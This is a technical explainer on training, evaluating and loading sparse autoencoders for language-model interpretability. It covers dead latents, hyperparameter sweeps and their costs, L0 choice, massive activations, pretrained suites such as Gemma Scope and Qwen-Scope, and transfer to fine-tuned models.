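Bricken and colleagues introduced resampling, which resets dead latents at intervals during training so that they point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run for their ReLU SAEs, which ended with few dead latents. The interval is one more setting to choose, and a latent reset late in the run has little training left.

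A simpler remedy is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the direction it writes. The two matrices can then diverge during training. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so with independent starting weights, a latent that fires would add something almost unrelated to what triggered it. A February 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that this kind of mismatch explains why some latents almost never fire. In its explanation, these latents never acquire a useful decoder direction, so training reduces their activation whenever they do fire.

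Warming up the sparsity penalty gives latents time to become useful before the full penalty applies. In April 2024, Anthropic raised the penalty coefficient λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training steps. Together with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, this left under 1% of latents dead without resampling. By January 2025, Anthropic was raising the penalty over the whole run. It also set the encoder biases so that each latent initially fired on a fraction 10,000/M of tokens, where M is the number of latents. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, this is 61% of tokens.

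The auxiliary loss, or AuxK, trains dead latents to predict what the rest of the SAE missed. At each step, the program

1. computes the remaining error, e = x − x̂;
2. takes the dead latents with the largest values before the sparsity rule, typically 512 of them;
3. decodes these latents alone to get a prediction ê of the error;
4. adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, multiplied by a small number such as 1/32.

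The toy SAE reconstructed (4, 1) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (1, 1). Suppose it had a dead fifth latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1 before the sparsity rule. Using this latent to predict the error would give (0.71, 0.71) and cut the squared error from 2 to 0.17. The gradient would push the latent's value towards 1.41, where the error disappears. Gao and colleagues put the extra compute at about 10%, because training already runs the encoder's forward pass for the main loss.

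AuxK can't revive every dead latent. Simon and colleagues point out that it applies ReLU before decoding, so a latent whose pre-activation is always negative still gets no gradient. AuxK mainly helped by stabilizing latents that would otherwise have died during training.

| Source | SAE | Remedy | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | 2 million latents, GPT-2 Small | None | Up to 90% |
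| Gao and colleagues (2024) | 16 million latents, GPT-4 | Transposed start and AuxK | 7% |
| Anthropic (2024) | Small language models | Transposed start and warm-up | Under 1% |
| Simon and colleagues (2026) | ESM3, layer 24 | None | About 75% |
| Simon and colleagues (2026) | ESM3, layer 24 | AuxK | About 25% |
| Simon and colleagues (2026) | ESM3, layer 24 | Centring | Near 0 |
| Brzozowski and Chung (2026) | 4,096 latents, ReLU, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B | None | About 20% |

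The two SAEs behind the drop from 90% to 7% dead latents differ in width and language model, so the comparison is not controlled. In the GPT-2 Small experiment, either transposed initialization or AuxK alone made the number of dead latents fall after an early spike in training.

Dead latents remain a problem in very sparse SAEs, even with AuxK. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents took much longer to revive in SAEs with fewer active latents, and that some of these SAEs never revived all of them. *SynthSAEBench* found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, especially in Matryoshka SAEs.

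### How runs multiply

Sparsity, learning rate, width and training length all affect the result, and they interact. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable learning rate falls with the square root of the width, so an SAE with four times as many latents needs about half the rate. Wider SAEs also need longer runs. On GPT-2 Small, the number of tokens needed for the loss to level off grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so doubling the width takes about 1.5 times as many tokens and three times as much compute for the SAE itself.

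Each hyperparameter added to a grid sweep multiplies the number of runs. For their ReLU baseline, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates, five L1 coefficients and two resampling intervals. A full grid of these values would take 40 runs for one width at one layer.

A newcomer might plan a sweep of six sparsities, three learning rates and three random seeds, which is 54 runs. If each run takes three hours and costs $8.22, like Chanin's on Gemma-2-2B, the sweep takes 162 GPU-hours and costs $444. Running four SAEBench evaluations on every SAE would add $197 to $395. Repeating the sweep at a second width would roughly double the cost, and covering five layers would multiply it by five.

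Caching the activations would cut the training cost, because the language model would run once instead of 54 times. This would remove about two thirds of the compute, based on the operation counts for SAEs with 32,768 latents. If running time fell in proportion, training would cost about $140.

A researcher can also search in stages, first trying three learning rates at one sparsity, then the other five sparsities at the best learning rate, and finally two more seeds of the best configuration. This takes 10 runs and costs $82, but it could miss a good combination, for example if the best learning rate depends on the sparsity.

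### Copying published settings

Some settings carry over to new layers and models if the researcher first rescales the activations to a standard average length. If one layer's activations are c times as long as another's, reconstructing them equally well gives c² times the squared error but only c times the L1 penalty, so λ would have to grow by a factor of c to keep the same balance. Anthropic removes this difference by scaling every dataset to an average length of √d, aiming to make λ mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes.

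Even with scaling, the same λ gives different L0 values across models and layers. In Anthropic's examples with 131,072 latents, a λ of 5 gave an L0 of 39 on the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 on an MLP in a four-layer model and 33 on that model's residual stream. With a λ of 2, the values were 100, 264 and 82. The published coefficient is a good starting point, but anyone who needs a particular L0 still has to adjust it. TopK and BatchTopK avoid this problem.

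Copying a complete recipe is safer than combining numbers from several. Anthropic suggested a learning rate of 0.00005 in 2024, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and 0.0002 in 2025, with batches of 32,768 and a different loss. In *Training SAEs*, Stevens collects settings from several laboratories and describes a combination that works: activations scaled to length √d, a learning rate that warms up and then decays to zero, and a limit of 1 on the length of the gradient. Stevens advises readers not to worry about subtracting the mean, because the decoder bias can learn it. That is reasonable when γ is low, but experiments by Simon and colleagues suggest that leaving the mean in would fail badly on some protein and vision models.

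A researcher using BatchTopK and a copied recipe could train one SAE at each of three L0 values, such as 50, 100 and 200, and then repeat the best run with two more seeds. These five runs take 15 GPU-hours and cost $41, less than a tenth of the cost of the full sweep.

### Picking a winner

A sweep is only useful if the researcher can tell which SAE is best, but there is no agreed measure of quality. Anthropic used the training loss as a stand-in, but losses with different sparsity coefficients aren't comparable, so researchers can't use the loss to choose the sparsity. Explained variance has a similar problem, because it usually rises with L0.

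Chanin tested the SAEBench scores and found two unreliable. One is the professions test, which switches off latents linked to gender. The other checks whether switching off the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unaffected. When these tests switched off 500 latents, scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Matryoshka SAEs owe part of their good reputation to the professions test, so their results on it deserve less weight.

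Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, much like a newcomer's small sweep. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable test of practical use was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

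The larger a sweep, the more likely it is that its best score is partly luck. Suppose all 18 combinations of sparsity and learning rate in the 54-run sweep were equally good. With one seed each, the top score would on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean by chance alone. Averaging three seeds per combination reduces this to about 1.05.

### Different seeds, different latents

Changing the seed also changes which latents the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and two runs with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than L1 SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

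In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in smaller SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to track surface details such as fragments of words. Removing many of them hardly affected reconstruction.

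Unstable latents aren't necessarily noise, since as a group they covered much the same part of activation space in every run, though each SAE divided it differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie along a curve in activation space, which an SAE can cover with many equally good sets of directions. If so, there is no single correct set for a sweep to find.

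Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training the combined SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but someone has to train the source SAEs first.

### When L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the wrong L0 damages an SAE's latents, although many researchers treat L0 as a matter of preference between sparsity and reconstruction. The experiment used artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, because a latent that covers several related features compensates for having too few active latents. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct.

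At an L0 of 5, a researcher who picked the SAE with the best reconstruction would reject the one with the true features. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the other had 4.88.

Real language models have no known list of features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of the correct L0. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns, which should be higher when latents share pieces of the same features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell much below 200, and sparse probing also worked best at around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

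An L0 of 200 may not be right for every model. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. Karvonen and colleagues, using a wider set of tasks, suggested 50 to 150. The measure also requires another sweep, because it needs SAEs at several L0 values. In the artificial experiments, an SAE that started with too high an L0 and came down to the correct value during training recovered the features, while one that started too low did not. This suggests choosing a slightly high L0 if only one run is possible.

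### Massive activations

A poor SAE can still have high explained variance. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these can put up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well will have very high explained variance, even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

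Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction. If the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share elsewhere

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the other directions held only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAEs left 33% of that share unexplained, but their overall explained variance was 99.96%. A difference of 0.01 percentage points in the overall figure between two runs in a sweep therefore corresponds to about nine percentage points of error in these directions, which are the ones that matter.

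The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which latents are important. Delisle and Tan switched off latents one at a time and ranked them by how much this damaged the model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents did not recur in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. TopK does not penalize large latent values, so an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different sets of partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out. Switching off one of these latents breaks the cancellation and badly damages the model's predictions.

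This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable latents account for most of an SAE's performance. However, only about 1% of latents rebuild the dominant direction, so random samples of stable and unstable latents would mostly miss them. Across whole SAEs, Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents were slightly more likely to recur.

The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred increased from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error in the remaining directions fell by up to 34%. For an SAE that is already trained, ranking only the latents not aligned with the dominant direction works nearly as well. Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE also raised recurrence on GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of reconstruction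 quality.

Subtracting the mean is not enough to fix the distortion, which Delisle and Tan found even after doing so. Leaving out the first token cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but does not work for Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on only 5 million different tokens, so the exact error rates may not apply to longer runs, but the published SAEs they checked have the same distortion to varying degrees. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the reported figure in Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times in the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

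### Aligned Training

Most remedies for dead or unstable latents add settings, which makes sweeps larger. Brzozowski and Chung tried to avoid this with Aligned Training, which requires each latent's encoder row and decoder column to have an inner product of 1. If an activation is 3 times a latent's decoder column, the encoder gives that latent a value of 3, before any bias. The toy SAE already meets this condition.

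In ordinary SAEs, many latents have an inner product near 1, but a second group has values near zero and is harder to interpret. Aligned Training rules out the second group. The program trains a free vector a for each latent with decoder column u, and computes the encoder row as

w = a + u(1 − a·u)/‖u‖²

For u = (1, 0) and a = (0.4, 0.3), the correction is (0.6, 0), so w = (1, 0.3) and w·u = 1.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the share of dead latents in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents from about 20% to nearly zero. It also improved reconstruction and made SAEs trained with different seeds agree more closely. Dead latents also fell in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and in runs of 500 million tokens.

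The evidence that the constraint improves latents in practice is weaker. Brzozowski and Chung tested usefulness with the professions test, one of the two scores Chanin advises against, and they tried only two fairly small language models. The constraint also doesn't stop a large average activation from keeping a latent's input below zero, so models with a high γ would probably still need centring. A newcomer can try the constraint without enlarging the sweep, but still has to choose the learning rate, width and L0.

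## Pretrained suites: who paid for them and what loading one costs

A researcher who downloads a pretrained SAE avoids the sweeps and failed runs because another team has already paid for them. Most downloadable SAEs belong to pretrained suites, which are published sets that cover many layers, places or widths for one model family. Google, Alibaba, Fudan University and the company Goodfire have all released suites, and they spent very different amounts on them.

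### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also covered three layers each of the 27B model and the chat version of the 9B model. The main release has over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total. Most come at several sparsity levels, bringing the number of SAEs to over 2,000. The team trained the narrowest SAEs, which have 16,384 latents, on 4 billion tokens each, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

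Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for Gemma Scope. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 3.15 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6.3 × 10²². An A100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about 140,000 hours for that, which would cost about $190,000 at $1.35 an hour. Google used its own TPU chips and also had to pay to store the activations, so its actual costs are unknown.

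With five sparsity levels for every SAE in the release, the 12dM formula predicts about 6 × 10²² operations, close to the reported figure. About half of these come from the SAEs with 131,072 latents, which cover every layer and place in the 9B model. Nearly a third come from the million-latent SAEs, although these cover only three layers in each of the two smaller models. Running the language models accounts for less than 1%, because many SAEs shared each stored activation.

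### Gemma Scope 2 and multi-layer models

Google DeepMind's second suite, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of ten models, the base and chat versions of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the chat SAEs from the base ones. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and four layers of each model have more options, including residual stream SAEs with a million latents.

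The suite has over a trillion parameters in total, but its technical paper gives neither the number of training tokens nor the total compute. If every parameter had been trained on 8 billion tokens, the most common figure in the first suite, training would have taken about 5 × 10²² operations. This estimate is rough because fine-tuned SAEs may need fewer tokens and some of the models require much less arithmetic.

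Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Its loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

where ŷ is the decoder's output. Transcoders are useful for circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer cause latents in later layers to fire. An MLP mixes its inputs in complicated ways that make such effects hard to follow. If transcoders stand in for the MLPs and the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct connection between two latents becomes linear. Suppose an active latent has a value of 3 and the decoder column (1, 0), and a later latent has the encoder row (0.5, 2). Ignoring the model's rescaling between layers, the first latent adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the second latent's input.

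A skip transcoder adds a linear term, W_skip x, to its prediction. The matrix W_skip models the linear part of the MLP's computation, and the latents model the rest. W_skip has d² entries, which makes a transcoder with 16,384 latents about 8% larger in Gemma 3 4B, where d is 2,560. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the versions with skip connections, which performed better throughout.

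Some features are spread across several layers, and single-layer SAEs can miss this or learn the same feature repeatedly. The suite therefore includes two kinds of multi-layer model. Crosscoders reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, and cross-layer transcoders predict the outputs of all the MLPs together. In both, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate decoder column for each layer it writes to. A model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 pairs of reading and writing layers, which is why the compute and memory needed grow roughly with the square of the layer count.

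Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, has 26 encoder and 26 decoder matrices. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of latents per layer has 26 encoder and 351 decoder matrices, which gives it about seven times as many parameters. With 52 layers, it would have 1,378 decoder matrices.

To reduce compute, McDougall and colleagues used a variant of Leo Gao's sparse kernels, GPU code that skips inactive latents. If 150 latents are active, the program uses at most 150 decoder columns for each layer, so the work of decoding grows only in proportion to the number of layers, as the work of encoding does. But sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so the team had to split the decoder weights across many chips.

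The team also shortened training by building the multi-layer models from latents in its finished single-layer SAEs, leaving out later latents that duplicated earlier ones. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest sizes. Its crosscoders cover four layers and need 10 decoder matrices, whereas covering all 62 layers of the 27B model would take 1,953. Cross-layer transcoders are more expensive to train, but they trace a given share of a prediction to fewer latents than single-layer transcoders do.

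### Suites for Llama and Qwen

Academic teams have built suites with much simpler infrastructure. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Fudan University, released *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, with two widths at four places in each of the 32 layers. They streamed the activations and report that one A100 is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size. They trained with TopK and then replaced it with a fixed threshold, so the published SAEs work like JumpReLU ones.

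Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It contains 544 TopK SAEs in 14 groups, counting each layer separately. Alibaba Cloud says the team sampled 0.5 billion tokens to train them. If each SAE was trained on those tokens once and all the SAEs for a model shared its forward passes, training the suite took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is just over 1% of the compute for Gemma Scope and would cost about $2,400 on rented A100s, excluding any trial runs.

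Qwen-Scope's shorter training explains much of the difference, since most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 16 times as many tokens. The shorter training probably makes Qwen-Scope's reconstruction only slightly worse. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the training length from 640 million tokens raised explained variance by less than one percentage point, even with 128K latents.

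The Qwen Team also left activations with extremely large norms out of training. These occurred most often at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Latents that fire there may be unreliable, because the SAEs had little or no training on such activations.

A separate group at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). They used 14 H20-3e GPUs and 5 to 9 billion tokens of public educational text, but don't report the training time. Based on the operation counts, training their roughly 450 SAEs would take about a month on those GPUs at 40% of maximum speed. When the paper appeared in June 2026, they promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

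He, Wang and colleagues found that SAEs on attention outputs damaged the model's predictions more than those on the residual stream or MLP outputs. In Gemma Scope, the residual stream SAEs did the most damage. A user therefore can't assume that the best place to use an SAE in one suite is also the best in another.

Goodfire chose larger models and covered far fewer layers. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) describes one SAE for layer 50 of the 70B model, with an L0 of 121, and another for layer 19 of the 8B model, with an L0 of 91. The company used them in its commercial interpretability service.

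In the table, a dash marks information missing from a suite's announcement or training details.

| Suite | Language models | Coverage | Design | Training tokens | Stated compute | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three places | JumpReLU | 4–16B per SAE | Over 20% of GPT-3's | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | Every layer, three places, plus transcoders and multi-layer models | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | – | – | CC-BY-4.0 |
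| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer, three places, plus transcoders | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | – | – | – |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer, residual stream | TopK | 0.5B | – | Qwen's own licence |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Every layer and three places for 1.7B and 4B; nine residual layers for 8B | JumpReLU | 5B, 7B and 9B | 14 H20-3e GPUs, time not given | – |
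| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each | Based on Anthropic's April 2024 recipe | – | – | – |

Training a suite no longer requires a laboratory's budget if the runs are short. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, trained on 110 million tokens of code. If one pass through the language model supplied the activations for all 64 SAEs, the final runs would take about 53 A100-hours and cost about $70. However, holding all the SAEs in memory at once would require several GPUs. Such a short run on code may also miss features that are rare or belong to other subjects.

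### Loading an SAE step by step

The SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is a convenient example. To load it with SAELens, a user writes one command with two names:

1. The release is `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`. Here "pt" stands for the pretrained base model and "res" for the residual stream.
2. The SAE is `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. The last word marks the default choice of sparsity.

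SAELens looks up the release in its registry, downloads the files from Hugging Face and builds the SAE. To load an SAE trained with SAELens but not in the registry, the user gives its Hugging Face repository name and the path inside the repository. SAELens can also load SAEs from a local disk.

SAEs in other formats need a custom loader, which takes more engineering time. *REINS SAE*, for example, provides SAEs for every layer of two Qwen3.5 models as plain PyTorch files. Each file in the code suite for Qwen3.8-27B also contains a scaling factor for the activations. Lieberum and colleagues built this scaling into Gemma Scope's published weights, so users can pass in raw activations.

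The settings file records the model's name, the SAE's place in the model, the length of the activations there (2,304 in this case) and the number of latents (16,384). The user should check these before attaching the SAE to the model. SAELens' *Usage Guide* explains three ways to attach it.

With TransformerLens, a single command runs the model with the SAE attached and then removes the SAE. Other commands return the latent values or let the user change them during the run. Gemma 3 models need a newer connection to TransformerLens that the guide describes as beta.

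With Hugging Face's own library, the user registers a hook, a short function that copies a layer's output whenever the model runs, and passes the copy to the SAE's encoder. With nnsight, a library for inspecting and changing a model's internal values, the user requests the same output inside a tracing block and can write a changed version back. The output of layer 12 is named `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens, while in Hugging Face's library and nnsight it is the output of `layers[12]`.

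Replacing an activation with its reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions worse, which can hide the effect of changing a latent. SAELens can correct for this by adding the reconstruction error back. The toy SAE from the first section reconstructed (4, 1) as (3, 0), an error of (1, 1). Adding the error restores (4, 1). Switching off the "French" latent then gives (1, 1), which differs from the original only by that latent's contribution.

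Small inconsistencies in the documentation can take a newcomer an hour or two to resolve. Older versions of SAELens returned the SAE together with its settings and sparsity data, while the current version returns only the SAE. The Gemma Scope 2 page for the 4B chat model still shows the older form. Its example also specifies layer 12 in a folder that covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, and uses a different release name from the one in the *Usage Guide*.

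The user also has to choose among many SAEs for the same layer. For most work on Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues recommend a residual stream SAE with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60. That L0 range is well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favoured for Gemma-2-2B, so a user who finds muddled latents could also try the suite's highest L0 setting.

### What Neuronpedia adds

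The downloaded weights don't show what any latent means. Neuronpedia provides a dashboard for each latent in the SAEs it hosts, with the texts that activate it and, in many cases, a label written by a language model. Without installing anything, users can search over 50 million latents and other vectors by label, enter their own text to see which latents respond, and test how a latent changes the model's output. *Announcing Neuronpedia* emphasises that nearly every page has its own link, which makes it easy to show colleagues a particular latent.

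Neuronpedia also helps users choose and load an SAE. Its page for the Gemma-2-2B SAE above, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, includes the SAE's scores on several benchmarks. Another page, *gemma-3-4b-it · 26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k*, gives the exact location of that transcoder's files on Hugging Face.

Someone who trains an SAE has to produce the dashboards and labels separately. Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, but the accompanying post provided a full set of dashboards for only two layers, plus dashboards for 5,000 latents in a third.

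If a language model reads 20 texts of 100 tokens to label each latent, labelling 16,384 latents takes 33 million tokens, and labelling about a million takes 2.1 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this costs $33 for the smaller SAE and about $2,100 for the larger one. The $33 is four times the cost of one of Chanin's 300-million-token training runs. Testing each label on new texts, as McDougall and colleagues did, could double the labelling cost. A project that needs only a few latents can avoid most of this expense by labelling just those.

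Neuronpedia doesn't offer all its tools for every published suite. On its *Qwen Scope* page, visitors can browse the latents but can't enter their own text. The *Qwen3-32B* page, which hosts SAEs that Karvonen released in May 2026, has the same limit. Users who want to test their own text on these SAEs have to run the language model themselves or ask Neuronpedia to enable the option.

### The cost of running a loaded SAE

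The 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B takes up 0.30 GB in full precision, so the 5.2 GB language model determines what hardware a user needs.

Encoding and decoding also add only about 7% to the compute for running the model up to layer 12. An A100 running at 40% of its maximum speed could process a million tokens in about 17 seconds, for less than a cent. Training a replacement on 4 billion tokens, the number Google used, would take about 32 hours on an H100 at the speed of Chanin's longer runs and cost about $88.

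Wider SAEs change this balance. The table gives the figures for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B.

| Latents | Parameters | Size in full precision | Operations per token | Compared with running the model to layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 75 million | 0.30 GB | 0.15 billion | 7% |
| 65,536 | 302 million | 1.2 GB | 0.60 billion | 30% |
| 262,144 | 1.2 billion | 4.8 GB | 2.4 billion | 120% |
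| 1,048,576 | 4.8 billion | 19.3 GB | 9.7 billion | 478% |

The million-latent SAE is almost four times as large as the language model, and the two together don't quite fit on a 24 GB GPU. Storing the SAE in 16 bits halves its size, so both fit. A user who only wants to know which latents fire can also skip the decoder, which halves the SAE's operations.

Loading a wide SAE takes at most a quarter of the memory needed to train it. At the speed Goodfire measured on an H100, training the million-latent SAE on 16 billion tokens would take about 850 hours and cost $2,300.

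Using a pretrained SAE still requires enough hardware to run the language model it was trained on. Llama 3.3 70B takes about 140 GB of memory in 16-bit precision, so using Goodfire's SAE for it requires at least two 80 GB GPUs unless the user compresses the model.

Circuit analysis can take much more memory because it requires a transcoder for every layer. For Gemma 3 27B, the 62 transcoders with 16,384 latents each take about 25 GB in 16-bit precision, including the skip connections. With 262,144 latents each, they take about 350 GB, over six times as much as the language model. Google DeepMind suggests using the narrower set for circuit analysis, especially with the larger models.

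## When a pretrained autoencoder does not fit, and what fine-tuning saves

A downloaded SAE can load without errors and still be wrong for a project. It may come from a different layer or an earlier version of the language model, or its training text may differ greatly from the text under study. It may also have an unsuitable width or L0, or lack a latent for the concept the user cares about. Testing for these problems takes minutes or hours. If an SAE fails a test, adapting it often takes much less compute than training a new one.

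### Tracing a bad score to its cause

Delta LM loss on the user's own text is the first thing to measure. For Gemma-2-2B, this requires running the model twice, once normally and once with reconstructed activations. The two runs together take about 10.4 billion operations per token, so an A100 at 40% of its maximum speed could test 100,000 tokens in under ten seconds.

A high loss has several possible causes. The user can separate them by testing the SAE in three settings:

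1. the original language model on ordinary text, similar to the SAE's training text;
2. the original model on the user's text;
3. the user's version of the model on the same text.

If the score in the first setting is far worse than the published one, that suggests a loading mistake. If the score gets much worse only in the second setting, the text is the problem. If it gets much worse only in the third, fine-tuning has changed the model too much.

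In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used these settings to test SAEs on two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained the SAEs on base models and then applied them to the chat versions. Moving from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by moving from the base model to the chat model. The Qwen2.5 SAEs hardly got worse in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data.

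### Loading mistakes that look like bad SAEs

The most common mistake is capturing activations at the wrong place. TransformerLens has separate names for the input and output of each layer, and the input to layer 16 is the output of layer 15. Someone who confuses a layer's input with its output is one layer off and may get a slightly worse reconstruction instead of an obvious failure.

Gemma Scope has less obvious traps. Its MLP SAEs read the MLP's output after a normalisation step, as McDougall and colleagues explain. The vector just before that step has the same length, so the program still runs if a user passes that vector instead. The attention SAEs read the combined outputs of the attention heads before the block's final matrix. In Gemma-2-2B, that vector has 2,048 numbers and the block's output has 2,304, so confusing the two stops the program. A user who suspects they have the wrong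 place can capture activations at several neighbouring places in one run and pass each set to the SAE. The right place should give the lowest reconstruction error.

Wrong scaling is harder to notice. In the toy SAE from the first section, the activation (4, 1) activates one latent. Scaling it to a quarter of its length, (1, 0.25), activates none, and scaling it to ten times its length activates two. So if an SAE with thresholds has an L0 far from the published value, the scaling may be wrong. A TopK SAE keeps k latents at any scale, so the user has to check its reconstruction error instead.

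Suites differ in the scaling they expect. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* multiplies activations by √d divided by their average length, while *olmo-3-7b-think-saes* takes raw activations. Settings files can also cause loading problems. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) needed a manual fix to load one Qwen SAE because its settings came from a different version of SAELens.

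An otherwise suitable SAE may fail on massive activations, such as those at the first token, if it was not trained on them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, applied an SAE from the base version of Qwen1.5-0.5B to the chat version. It explained 59% of the variance when they excluded activations with unusually large norms, which occurred on less than 0.2% of tokens. With those tokens included, explained variance was −160%, so guessing the average activation every time would have been more accurate. In Mistral-7B, some newlines and paragraph symbols also had activations with very large norms.

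The user can find this problem within minutes by plotting the error against activation length, then keep the original activations at the affected tokens and replace only the others. Published scores may already exclude these tokens. McDougall and colleagues leave special tokens out of their evaluations, and one SAELens example skips the first token when calculating L0.

### When someone has fine-tuned the language model

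In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found early evidence that an SAE trained on a base model can still work after the model is fine-tuned. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of base and chat models, then tested each SAE on the other model. Excluding activations with unusually large norms, the base SAE raised the loss of Mistral-7B's chat version by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model itself.

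Using the base model's SAE on the chat model failed completely for the first-generation Gemma 2B, raising the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. This model's base and chat weights are unusually different, so comparing the weights is a useful check before loading an SAE.

Whether a pretrained autoencoder fits also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in many missing tokens at once instead of generating text from left to right. At five of six depths, SAEs trained on the base model did about as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, but at the deepest layer the two sets gave clearly different results.

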